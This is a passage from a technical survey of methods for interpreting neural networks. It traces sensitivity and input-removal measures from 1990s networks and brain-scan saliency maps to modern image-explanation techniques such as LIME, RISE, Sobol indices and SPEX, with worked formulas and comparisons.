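Even the exact derivative differs between the two networks, because it describes what would happen at values like 0.01, which the input never takes. Switching the input between its two actual values, much as Baxt did with his patients' findings, gives the same answer for both networks.

Two networks trained on the same data usually differ in their answers too, at least slightly. Training starts from random weights and can stop at any of many "local minima", where no small change in the weights reduces the error. In the breast cancer example, uniformity of cell size accounted for 22% of the squared weights on average over 30 runs but 34% in the final network. Takenaga and colleagues' two networks for digits even led them to delete different inputs.

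### Making the results more stable

*Robust Interpretation of Neural Network models* (1997) treats these local minima as the main obstacle to interpreting a network, and proposes a way to make the estimated effects depend less on a particular training run. The method worked well in tests on data simulated from known models, and it could also reveal interactions. However, the paper warns that networks "may sometimes be misinterpreted", especially when the network's approximation to the true model is less robust.

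*Interpreting neural-network results* (2001), a longer simulation study, concludes more confidently that the method can reliably interpret networks trained with enough regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated functions. It also applies the method to a network that predicted whether patients would die within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis.

Its other condition is that the network must have skip-layer connections, which run directly from the inputs to the output. With direct weights $a_{ik}$, the sum arriving at output $k$ becomes

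$$u_k=\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_{ik}x_i+\sum_{j=1}^{J}v_{jk}z_j+\phi_k$$

The direct weights can represent a straight-line effect by themselves, so the hidden units only have to represent departures from it. Without the direct weights, several hidden units have to combine their curves to approximate a straight line, and they can do this in many different ways. This is probably why including the direct weights makes the interpretation more stable.

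A common kind of regularization is weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error that training minimises:

$$E+\lambda\sum w^2$$

Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa tested sixteen methods for choosing inputs on seven classification problems. They added one useless random input to each problem and averaged each input's score over ten networks. They removed inputs in order of score, trained at least ten new networks on each remaining set, and looked for the set that gave the best accuracy.

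Weight decay made the methods' results more similar. With it, four of the methods based on sensitivities had identical accuracies and numbers of inputs on all seven problems, which they hadn't had without it. But on data about liver disorders, where all four chose five inputs with or without weight decay, their accuracy fell from 69.5% to about 65% with it. Across the sixteen methods, weight decay generally helped the worst and harmed several of the best. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa advised against using it for choosing inputs.

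This result shows that agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right. If the penalty pushes the ten networks towards the same poor solution, every method that describes those networks accurately will give the same poor ranking. The result doesn't contradict the simulation study, which was about interpreting effects rather than choosing inputs.

### What the measures agreed on

The methods were most reliable at finding a few inputs that the network could do without. They often found the strongest inputs too, but the ranking of the rest depended on the measure and the training run. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Steppe's work with the nine infrared-image features mentioned earlier. The network had to distinguish tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers from everything else, using features such as an object's length-to-width ratio, its maximum brightness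 and its contrast with the background.

She trained 30 networks with four hidden units each on the same 550 examples, using different starting weights and a different random division of the examples each time. Their average error was 3.3% on the training examples and 9.4% on the examples used to monitor training. She then averaged each feature's scores over the 30 networks and compared the rankings from measures based on derivatives, weights and changes in the error.

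The derivatives and the weights gave similar rankings, so a weight-based score was good enough for a quick ranking, but it made the important features stand out less. When Steppe used derivatives, the top-ranked feature scored about 4.5 times as high as the bottom-ranked one, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 times as high when she used weights.

Two measures ranked the features very differently from the others. Both came from techniques for trimming networks and used approximations to estimate how much the error would change without a feature. Both ranked the same feature best and the same feature worst, with the best scoring 10 times as high as the worst on one measure and 60 times as high on the other. By the other measures, these two features were almost equally important, and the one ranked worst scored slightly higher. Steppe recommended neither measure, because they needed extra assumptions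 and gave no better results.

She also found that, for any given feature, a single common factor accounted for 70% to 94% of the variation in all the measures from one network to another. When a feature scored unusually high on one measure in a particular network, it usually did on the others too. So most of the variation between training runs came from real differences in how much the networks used each feature, rather than from unreliable measures. Averaging over 30 networks therefore describes a typical network, which may differ from the one somebody actually uses.

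Steppe then deleted features one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trained new networks on the rest. With every ranking, including the two unusual ones, she could delete one to three features with little or no loss of accuracy. After three deletions, the results varied greatly with the measure. She had calculated all the scores while the nine features were still in the network, and many of the remaining features would have ranked differently if she had recalculated them.

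However, accuracy after deletion is a lenient test when many sets of inputs work equally well. On Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa's breast cancer problem, each of the sixteen methods without weight decay found a set of inputs that gave between 97.7% and 99.6% correct answers. These sets ranged in size from 9 to 29 inputs.

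## Could these methods be applied to images in the 1990s?

They could, but most people who trained networks on images first reduced them to far fewer inputs. The network that Takenaga and colleagues probed received 12 features of each digit instead of its pixels. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, call this kind of hand-crafted data reduction standard practice when there were few examples. Sensitivity analysis could handle the resulting short list of inputs, but it could rank only the chosen features. It couldn't show which parts of the image mattered, or whether the features had left out something useful.

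Some networks did receive pixels, usually from very small images. Rowley (1998), in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, describes a detector that examined windows of 20 by 20 pixels. To find out which parts of a face it used, Rowley and his co-authors divided each window into 100 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, replaced one patch at a time with random noise in every test image, and measured the network's error. This is input removal, with four neighbouring pixels treated as one input. The two networks they tested relied most on the eyes, then the nose, then the mouth.

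The detector's behaviour on real photographs fits this result. It could still find a face with one eye hidden, though less reliably, and hiding the nose or mouth had a smaller effect. It also tended to miss people whose glasses reflected light, because it relied on the eyes being darker than the rest of the face.

Averaging over many photographs made sense for the face detector only because the eyes were in roughly the same place in every window. Averaging also makes sense for brain scans once software has aligned them to a common template, and brain research produced a much larger example.

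### More voxels than scans

Mørch and colleagues worked with positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which are three-dimensional images that measure brain activity indirectly. Each scan had 128 × 128 × 48 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or 786,432 in total. The researchers masked out all but 34,863 of them.

Each of the two data sets contained 64 scans, eight from each of eight people. In the first set, the people moved their eyes at eight rates, and a network learned to predict the rate from the scan. In the second, the people touched their fingers to their thumb during half the scans and rested during the others, and a network learned to tell the two apart.

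With 34,863 inputs and 64 examples, learning is "ill-posed", meaning the data don't determine a single answer. Suppose there is only one scan, with two voxels that both equal 1, and the correct output is 1. A network that adds up its weighted inputs gets this right with weights of (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) or (100, −99). The sensitivities of such a network are its weights, so these four networks would give four different maps even though they all fit the data perfectly.

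The solution was to describe each scan by how it differs from the average along a few directions. Principal component analysis finds the direction $b_1$ along which the training scans vary most, then the direction $b_2$, at right angles to the first, along which they vary most in what is left, and so on. Each direction is itself a pattern over the whole brain. Once the average scan has been subtracted, 64 scans can vary along at most 63 directions. If $x$ is a scan minus the average, the network receives the $K$ numbers

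$$p_k=\sum_{i=1}^{d}b_{ki}x_i$$

and calculates

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}v_j\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{jk}p_k\Bigr)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function like the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. The weight from voxel $i$ to hidden unit $j$ is now $\sum_k w_{jk}b_{ki}$. All 34,863 of these weights depend on at most 63 adjustable numbers per hidden unit, an arrangement that Mørch and colleagues call "massive weight sharing".

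If the network uses all the directions, projecting the training scans loses no information about them, because each scan can be rebuilt exactly from its projections. Training directly on the voxels wouldn't have extracted anything more. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training scans, so weights that start as a combination of those scans remain one.

In the two-voxel example, projection gives the weights (½, ½). This is sensible, but the data don't show that the two voxels are equally important. The network also ignores anything in a new scan that lies outside the directions found in the training scans.

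### Removing one voxel at a time

Mørch and colleagues defined the saliency of a voxel as the change in training error when somebody removes that voxel and retrains the network. Removing voxel $i$ means setting $b_{ki}$ to zero in every direction $k$. If $B$ holds the original directions, $B^{(i)}$ the altered ones, and $W$ and $W'$ the weights before and after retraining, the saliency is

$$\delta E_i=E(W',B^{(i)})-E(W,B)$$

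Because $x$ is measured from the average scan, removing a voxel has the same effect as setting it to its average. Until the network is retrained, this is the same test that Moody and Utans used on ten financial ratios. Applying it to the scans, with the retraining included, would require retraining the network 34,863 times.

Mørch and colleagues avoided this with two approximations. The first was to skip the retraining. Neighbouring voxels have similar values, so removing one should hardly change the best weights for the others. They assumed this change would be roughly inversely proportional to the number of voxels. They note that retraining is essential when there are only a few inputs.

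They then used derivatives to estimate the remaining change in error. The first-order estimate is Moody's quick approximation, apart from a constant that is the same for every voxel. This approximation is the average, over all the scans, of the derivative of the squared error multiplied by the distance from the voxel's value to its average. One backward pass for each scan gives the derivatives for every voxel, so 64 passes replace 34,863 retrainings. Mørch and colleagues also calculated a second-order term, which roughly estimates the squared change in the output that the first-order formula leaves out.

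To check the estimates, they calculated the actual change in error for three slices of the brain. The actual, first-order and second-order maps looked almost identical. But they calculated the "actual" change without retraining too, so this confirms only the second approximation.

They also tested whether input size mattered by reducing a single slice to nine different resolutions, with up to about 6,000 voxels, and repeating the whole analysis at each one. The approximation error fell as the number of voxels rose, and for large inputs the first-order term was enough.

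This happens because each voxel has less effect on the output when there are more of them. Suppose $m$ voxels carry the same signal and the network spreads its weight evenly over them. When one voxel is removed, the first-order term of the change in output is proportional to $1/m$ and the second-order term is proportional to $1/m^2$. Going from 100 voxels to 1,000 makes the first-order term 10 times smaller and the second-order term 100 times smaller. A high-dimensional input was therefore an advantage for this calculation.

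The same dilution makes the map harder to interpret, because each voxel in a large region gets a low score, like the duplicate inputs in the earlier example. Mørch and colleagues displayed their maps as surfaces enclosing the most salient voxels. A large region could disappear from such a picture even if the network relied on it as much as on a small one.

Some scores were negative, meaning that removing the voxel appeared to improve the fit, and they treated these as zero. This may have hidden a lot of the saliency. Shrinking all the inputs by a tiny fraction has the same effect as shrinking the weights they feed into by the same fraction, which doesn't change the error to first order in a fully trained network. All the voxels' first-order scores must therefore sum to zero, with as much negative saliency as positive.

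### What the brain maps showed

In the eye-movement task, the largest cluster of salient voxels was in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. In the finger task, the map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex, which is involved in movement and touch. Both are plausible places to find task-related activity, and the networks were trained without being given any information about which regions were relevant.

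For the eye movements, the map also agreed with other analyses of the same data, including statistical parametric mapping, which tests each voxel separately for a link with the task. This is encouraging, but the analyses shared the same eight people and the same noise. Agreement was also partly a goal of the method, rather than purely a test of it. Hansen and Rieger recall that statistical parametric mapping dominated the field at the time and that the work on neural networks strongly aimed to match its maps.

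There was no known right answer to compare the maps with, and they measured only how removing voxels would change the training error. Mørch and colleagues chose the training error because, with so few scans, any estimate of the change in error on new scans would have been inaccurate. But a network can use some voxels to fit chance patterns in its 64 training scans. Removing those voxels would also raise the training error, so the maps couldn't distinguish them from voxels that would help with a new person's scan.

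### Would other people's scans give the same map?

Researchers can estimate how much a map depends on chance by splitting the people into two halves, training a separate model on each and comparing the two maps. If the maps are $m_1=m+\varepsilon_1$ and $m_2=m+\varepsilon_2$, with independent errors of equal size, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{2}\right)=\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{2}\right)$$

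The left side can be estimated from the two maps, and the right side is the uncertainty of their average. Repeating this with different splits gives a more stable estimate. Dividing each voxel's score by its standard deviation then shows which voxels stand out from the noise. Hansen and Rieger recommend this brain-imaging technique, NPAIRS, to people who make importance maps for modern networks. NPAIRS doesn't cover differences between methods of making a map. Researchers have handled those separately by putting the maps on a common scale and averaging them.

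Brain researchers applied the technique to sensitivity maps, which don't require removing anything. Ulrik Kjems, one of Mørch's co-authors, and his colleagues developed a version in 2002 that built on Zurada's work. For each scan, it takes the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct class, calculates the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to each voxel, and averages the squares:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial\log p(c_n\mid x^{(n)})}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

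This is the formula when the classes are equally common. With two classes and $p=\sigma(u)$, the derivative is $(1-p)\,\partial u/\partial x_i$. For a scan that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, the factor $1-p$ is only 0.01, so scans with a lower predicted probability for the correct class can dominate the map.

Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011), in *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, extended the approach to kernel models, which are non-linear classifiers but not neural networks. In a 2012 follow-up, *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues showed how reproducible such maps can be. Six people saw a flickering checkerboard on the left of a screen, on the right, on both sides or not at all. Each scan had 75,257 voxels. The researchers trained the model on three people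 and tested it on the other three, for all ten ways of dividing the group in half.

In one task, the model had to identify which of the four displays the person was seeing. In the other, it only had to say whether exactly one side was flickering, which is the XOR problem again. The sensitivity map for each task averaged the squared derivatives for every class, not only the correct one. With two classes, this multiplies the derivative by $1-p$ for one class and by $p$ for the other, so the important voxels no longer disappear from the map when the model is confident. Both maps highlighted the visual cortex, and in both tasks the correlation between the maps from the two halves averaged 0.81.

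Maps that kept the signs of the derivatives were much less reproducible in the XOR task, with a correlation of 0.36, probably because opposite slopes cancelled. More activity from the left side makes "exactly one" more likely when the right side is off and less likely when the right side is on.

Rasmussen and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping scans with similar activity and derivatives, then making a separate signed map for each group. The groups matched the original displays almost perfectly, even though the model had never received labels for the displays. Reproducibility rose to between 0.53 and 0.61, still well below that of the squared maps.

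### Tests on simulated brain data

A reproducible map can still be wrong, so in *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification*, Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues (2018) tested maps against a known answer. They took real scans of 21 people watching short film clips and shuffled the voxels and category labels to destroy any existing patterns. They then added weak artificial signals to selected voxels. Each scan had 28,586 voxels, and the patterns for the five categories overlapped partly or completely.

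They compared four ways of scoring a voxel:

- the network's weight for the voxel;
- the weight multiplied by the voxel's value;
- the change in the output after removing the voxel;
- layer-wise relevance propagation, a newer method that divides the output among the inputs.

They trained the network 1,000 times and counted how often each voxel's score was higher than expected by chance. To estimate chance scores, they trained it another 1,000 times with shuffled labels. With 28,586 voxels and a 1% significance level, about 280 voxels would pass by chance in a single run.

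With tens of thousands of inputs and a known answer, removing one voxel at a time produced maps that located the artificial patterns, even though the signals were too weak for a separate test of each voxel to detect. The raw weights produced too many false positives.

However, this was a favourable test. The network had no hidden layer, so it couldn't represent the interactions that cause trouble for many of these methods. All 1,000 runs used the same 21 people, so they showed how much the map depended on training but not how much it would change with different people. Shuffling the voxels separately in each scan must also have removed much of the noise that neighbouring voxels normally share.

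On the original film-clip data, where the network had to identify the viewer's emotion, the maps included areas known to process emotions, such as the amygdala, but also many visual areas. Gotsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the network was probably using the appearance of the clips as well as the viewers' emotions, which they couldn't have learned from its accuracy alone.

### A voxel with no signal can still matter

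Noise that several voxels share creates a different problem, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described in 2014. Suppose that one voxel measures a signal $s$ plus some noise $n$, and a second voxel measures only the noise:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The task is to predict $s$. The second voxel, $x_2$, is useless by itself, but the best model, $f=x_1-x_2$, uses it to remove the noise and recover $s$ exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses the same example and calls inputs like $x_2$ suppressor variables.

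If $s$ and $n$ are independent, with averages of 0 and variances of 1 and 4, the measures described so far give these scores:

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in error after setting it to its average | 5 | 4 |
| Rise in error after shuffling it | 10 | 8 |
| Rise in error after deleting it and retraining | 1 | 0.8 |

All of them give $x_2$ a high score, and they describe the model correctly, because any model this accurate would need $x_2$. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the second part of the brain is involved in the task. A device that only has to read brain activity accurately should use both voxels, but a surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where the signal comes from.

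For the surgeon's question, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights $w$ of a linear model into a "pattern" that shows how strongly each voxel varies with the model's output:

$$a=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x)\,w}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, $w=(1,-1)$ and the variance of the output is 1, so

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

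With this correction, the voxel without any signal scores zero. Brain researchers still use the correction. In 2026, *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* combined it with 10,000 bootstrap samples to find which voxels had reliable weights.

The correction doesn't carry over well to networks with hidden units. In the checkerboard task, if all four displays are equally common, activity from the left side is uncorrelated with whether exactly one side is flickering. A pattern based on covariance would give that activity a score of zero, although it contains half of the information needed.

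Mørch and colleagues' maps could also have included suppressor voxels, because voxels in PET scans share noise such as differences in overall blood flow. However, the maps agreed with statistical parametric mapping, which tests each voxel separately and so wouldn't normally highlight one that contained only noise. The main cluster in the visual cortex is therefore probably not the result of suppression, but the agreement is weaker evidence about the fainter parts of the maps.

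### Moving the road instead of the pixels

Another approach was to change something meaningful in the image and observe how the hidden units responded. Pomerleau and Touretzky published this method in 1993, and *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) explains it in detail. Pomerleau's network, ALVINN, steered a van using an image of the road reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. Its 30 outputs each represented a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right.

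Pomerleau first drew the weights from all the pixels to a hidden unit as a picture. Some pictures were easy to interpret. For example, one hidden unit had positive weights in the shape of a road on the left of the image, and it pushed the network to steer left. Other pictures had no obvious meaning. Even a unit that clearly detected the left edge of the road had large weights at the far right of the image that he couldn't explain.

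He therefore varied the position and direction of the road in the input images and recorded each hidden unit's activation $z_j$. He multiplied this by the unit's weight to the output for the correct steering direction, $c$:

$$\text{contribution of unit } j=z_j\,v_{jc}$$

He plotted the result as a surface over the road's position and direction. The surface for one unit that looked like a left-turn detector showed that the unit also helped the van go straight. On a straight road, its activation and its weight to the "straight ahead" output were both negative, so its contribution to that output was positive.

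In a network with four hidden units, two switched on the correct output. The other two kept the wrong outputs switched off, which Pomerleau found by plotting their contributions to an incorrect steering direction. They had seemed harmful because they also inhibited the correct output for almost every position of the road.

The surfaces also revealed faults. Pomerleau trained one network on a stretch of road without left turns. Its weights looked normal, but when he varied the road, the output for the correct direction was strongly negative wherever the van needed to turn left. An engineer could find the fault this way before the van reached a left turn.

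Pomerleau's approach avoids the difficulty of having hundreds of pixels by varying only the road's position and direction. Twenty values of each make 400 images, however many pixels each image has. Moving the road also changes many pixels together, so the result still looks like a road. But the investigator has to decide in advance what to vary and be able to produce the images. If the network had learned to steer by a row of trees beside the road, surfaces plotted over only the road's position and direction might never show it.

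## How many probes would an image need?

Varying only the position and direction of a road keeps the number of test images in the hundreds. Changing the pixels themselves can take far more runs of the network, depending on the question. The table compares 12 named inputs with a 28 by 28 grey image (784 pixels) and a 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 values, three per pixel).

| What to try | Number | 12 inputs | 784 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
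|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input, up and down | $2d$ | 24 | 1,568 | 301,056 |
| Each pair of inputs | $d(d-1)/2$ | 66 | 306,936 | 11.3 billion |
| Each subset of inputs, kept or removed | $2^d$ | 4,096 | about $10^{236}$ | about $10^{45{,}313}$ |
| Ten levels of each input, in every combination | $10^d$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{784}$ | $10^{150{,}528}$ |

A pair takes only one new run if the investigator has kept the results of the single changes. Let $f_0$ be the original output, $f_i$ and $f_m$ the outputs after changing one input, and $f_{im}$ the output after changing both. The interaction is

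$$f_{im}-f_i-f_m+f_0$$

which is zero if the two effects simply add up.

In timings from *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021), a standard image network called ResNet50 completed about 600 runs a second on a graphics processor. At that speed, changing each value of the colour image up and down would take about eight minutes, and testing every pair would take about seven months. No computer could finish the runs in the last two rows for either image, and full coverage was already impractical with a dozen inputs.

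### What the weights save

Anyone who has the weights can avoid the first row of the table, because backpropagation gives the derivatives for all inputs at once, for about as much arithmetic as a few ordinary runs. Fel and colleagues' gradient map took 0.03 seconds, compared with eight minutes for finite differences. For Mørch and colleagues' brain scans, two-sided changes would have taken about 4.5 million runs instead of 64 backward passes. As the number of pixels grows, finite differences therefore become impractical much sooner than sensitivity analysis itself does.

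The weights also help with pairs. One can calculate the gradient, change one value in the image, and calculate the gradient again. The difference shows how that value affects the slopes for all the others. Doing this for every value of the colour image takes 150,529 gradients, or about 80 minutes at the speed above, but it produces 11.3 billion numbers about the neighbourhood of one image. Testing all of the roughly 570 trillion groups of three values would take 11 years even with gradients, and recognising an eye probably involves many more than three pixels. The weights do not help with coverage, because each gradient still describes only one point.

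### Screening inputs and dividing up the variance

Statisticians faced a similar problem with computer simulations of physical systems, which could have dozens of inputs and take a long time to run. In 1991 Max Morris proposed screening for the important inputs using what he called elementary effects, which Scholbeck and colleagues describe as finite differences with variable step sizes.

The method starts at a random point and changes the inputs one at a time by a fairly large step, keeping each change, until every input has changed once. Consecutive runs differ in only one input, so $d+1$ runs give one effect for each input. Repeating this from $r$ random starting points takes $r(d+1)$ runs. With ten starting points, that is 130 runs for 12 inputs, 7,850 for the small image and about 1.5 million for the colour one.

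The mean and standard deviation of an input's effects then have the same interpretation as those of its sensitivities, so a large standard deviation again means either that the input interacts with others or that its effect is nonlinear. With so few runs, rare effects are easy to miss. If an input matters at only 1% of starting points, ten random starts will miss its effect about 90% of the time.

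Ilya Sobol's method, from the early 1990s, separates interactions from individual effects. Kowalski and Kusy, in *Determining the significance of features with the use of Sobol method*, set out how it splits a function of independent inputs into parts:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<m}f_{im}(x_i,x_m)+\dots+f_{12\dots d}(x_1,\dots,x_d)$$

Each subset of the inputs has one part, so there are $2^d$ parts. Each part except the constant $f_0$ averages to zero over each of its own inputs, so the variances of the parts add up to the variance of $f$. A Sobol index is one part's share of that variance.

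Nobody has to calculate all $2^d$ indices. Most users want two numbers for each input:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb E[f\mid x_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},\qquad S_{Ti}=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid x_{\text{others}})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The first-order index $S_i$ measures the effect of input $i$ alone. With independent inputs, it is the variance of that input's partial dependence curve divided by the variance of $f$. The total index $S_{Ti}$ adds every interaction that involves the input. For the earlier function $x_1x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, because the inputs affect the output only through their interaction.

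To estimate the total index $S_{Ti}$, one draws random points, replaces input $i$ in each with a new random value, and averages the squared changes in the output. Half that average, divided by the variance of $f$, is the estimate. If the network is exactly right and its inputs are independent, the permutation importance found by shuffling input $i$, measured by squared error, equals $2 S_{Ti} \operatorname{Var}(f)$.

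Estimating both indices for every input takes $N(d+2)$ runs, where $N$ is the number of random points. With $N=1{,}000$, that is 14,000 runs for 12 inputs, 786,000 for the small image and about 150 million for the colour one. Neighbouring pixels also violate the assumption that inputs are independent.

Kowalski and Kusy used Sobol's method on three medical datasets with 9, 13 and 22 features. They used probabilistic neural networks, which store the training examples and use them to estimate how common each class is near a new example. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the ninth feature had an index of 0.40, about twice that of the next two. In that dataset's usual order, the ninth feature is mitoses, which ranked last by its weights in Ohno-Machado and Bialek's network. The type of network and the choice of points may each explain some of the difference. Mitoses rarely vary among real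 patients, but Sobol's method varies every input over its whole range.

### Changes in one input never reach the corners

In *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010), Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni used geometry to argue against changing one input at a time. Suppose that every input runs from 0 to 1, so that all the possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1. Changing a single input from the centre moves the point by at most ½. All the points one can reach in this way therefore lie inside a ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces of the cube. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

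$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 52% in 3 dimensions and about 0.03% in 12. For 784 pixels it is less than $10^{-889}$. The rest of the volume is towards the corners, where many inputs are far from their middle values at the same time. In 12 dimensions, a random point is typically about 1 from the centre, or twice the radius of the ball.

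The argument is a good warning, but the percentages exaggerate what single changes cover. Even in three dimensions, where the figure is 52%, these changes only explore three lines through the cube. The argument also depends on the investigator starting at the centre, whereas Ruck and Friedman moved one input at a time from each training example, which can lie anywhere in the cube. Missing the corners matters when inputs interact, but if a network simply adds up the effects of its inputs, the single changes already predict what happens there.

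### Random points find averages but miss rare cases

Random sampling does reach the corners, and it estimates averages well for any number of inputs. If the output has a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of its average over $N$ random points is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

The formula for the error of a random-sampling estimate doesn't include the number of inputs. With 10,000 random points, one can estimate how often a network answers "yes" to within about one percentage point, whether the network has 12 inputs or 150,528.

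Finding a rare region is much harder. If the region fills a share $p$ of the cube, the chance that every random point misses it is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

We therefore need about $3/p$ points for a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once. Suppose a network responds only when the 25 pixels in a particular 5 by 5 patch, about 3% of a 28 by 28 image, form a certain pattern of dark and light. If each pixel is equally likely to be dark or light, one random image in 34 million has the pattern, and the search would take about 100 million images.

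The average is still accurate, because such a rare response hardly affects it. Morris's averages and Sobol's indices can miss the pattern for the same reason, even though a rare response may be what the investigator is looking for. Photographs are extremely rare among random images, nearly all of which look like static, so an average over the whole cube mostly describes how the network responds to static.

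### Hiding regions of a real image

More recent methods start with a real image and hide parts of it. They also group the pixels, as Rowley had done with his 2 by 2 patches. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, divides an image into connected patches called superpixels. It hides random combinations of them, runs the network on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output based on which patches are visible. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original.

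Fifty patches have about $10^{15}$ combinations, but a linear model of them has only 51 coefficients. LIME can therefore work with relatively few runs, and the user chooses how many. However, it does not capture detail within a patch or interactions between patches. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that its results depend strongly on a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original.

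RISE, published by Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko in 2018, covers the image with random masks on a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7. Instead of fitting a linear model, it averages the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a high output. A region scores highly if the output tends to be high when the region is visible. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, RISE used 8,000 runs per image, as its developers recommended.

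Random masks can reveal that a region matters even when hiding it alone has no effect. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of a cat's ears is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either ear alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. But if random masks show each ear independently half the time, the output averages 1 when the left ear is visible and 0.5 when it isn't. RISE would mark both ears as important, but its map wouldn't show that either ear alone is enough.

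Fel and colleagues used Sobol indices to measure this kind of interaction. They divided the image into an 11 by 11 grid and faded each of the 121 cells by a random amount toward a plain background. With $N=32$, this took $32\times(121+2)=3{,}936$ runs. If each ear in the cat example is either visible or hidden, its first-order index is 1/3 and its total index is 2/3, so half of its influence comes from its interaction with the other ear. In one of their own examples, the tips of a lynx's ears mattered only when an eye was visible.

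They compared the methods using two tests. The "pointing game" counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The deletion test replaces pixels with grey, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures how quickly the network's score for the correct class falls. A lower deletion score is better. The pointing results below are for ResNet50 on two photo collections, VOC and COCO, and the deletion results are for a related network, ResNet50V2.

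| Method | Runs | Pointing, VOC | Pointing, COCO | Deletion | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one forward and one backward pass | 72.3% | 35.0% | 0.174 | 0.03 s |
| Grad-CAM | one forward and one partial backward pass | 90.4% | 57.3% | 0.141 | 0.015 s |
| RISE | 8,000 | 86.4% | 54.7% | 0.127 | 13.2 s |
| Total Sobol index | 3,936 | 89.6% | 57.3% | 0.121 | 6.4 s |

The plain gradient was only slightly better on VOC than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 69.6% on VOC and 27.8% on COCO. The Sobol method did better than RISE on every measure with half as many runs. But Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values and gradients at a late layer, pointed about as accurately as the Sobol method and was more than 400 times faster. The thousands of runs are mainly worthwhile for someone who can't access the network's internals, though the Sobol method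 also did better than Grad-CAM in the deletion test.

Fel and colleagues warn that the pointing game assumes the network uses the same parts of an image as a person would. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation of it would lose points. The deletion test avoids this assumption but depends on how the network responds to grey patches.

The number of runs also affects how stable a map is. Fel and colleagues used Sobol and RISE to make maps of 500 images on a 7 by 7 grid, with 10,000 runs per image, and compared them with maps from fewer runs. The rank correlation was 0.80 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 runs, and 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE after 7,000. Some of the disagreement may have come from unimportant cells with nearly equal scores, but RISE's recommended number of runs still doesn't seem enough to settle the full ranking of 49 cells.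 Reducing Sobol to 492 runs raised its deletion score from 0.121 to 0.151, which is worse than RISE's score with 8,000 runs.

Occlusion, which hides one region at a time, had a deletion score of 0.350, worse than the 0.235 from deleting pixels in random order. Occlusion misses interactions between regions, which would explain a mediocre score but probably not one worse than chance. Changing many inputs together is not always better than changing one at a time. On film reviews, removing one word at a time gave the best deletion scores of all the methods Fel and colleagues tested. They attribute the Sobol method's weaker result there to its masks, which removed about half the words at once and often took out the ones that mattered most.

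The Sobol method loses fine detail. In a 224 by 224 image, each cell of the grid is about 20 pixels wide, so an eye and part of the cheek may share a score. The total index also doesn't identify which cells interact. The 121 cells form 7,260 pairs to check, and about $10^{36}$ subsets.

### Assuming that few interactions matter

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, tries to find the interacting groups without checking them all. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed it for language models, where the inputs are usually words or sentences and hiding a word means replacing it with a marker. Let $m_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The model's output for any mask can then be written exactly as

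$$f(m)=\sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}m_i}$$

where $T$ runs over all $2^d$ subsets of the words. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures the joint effect of the words in $T$. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that those involve only a few words each. It then finds them as follows.

1. It runs the model on 256 masks, designed so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and the outputs reveal the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one, and the sum is close to its value.
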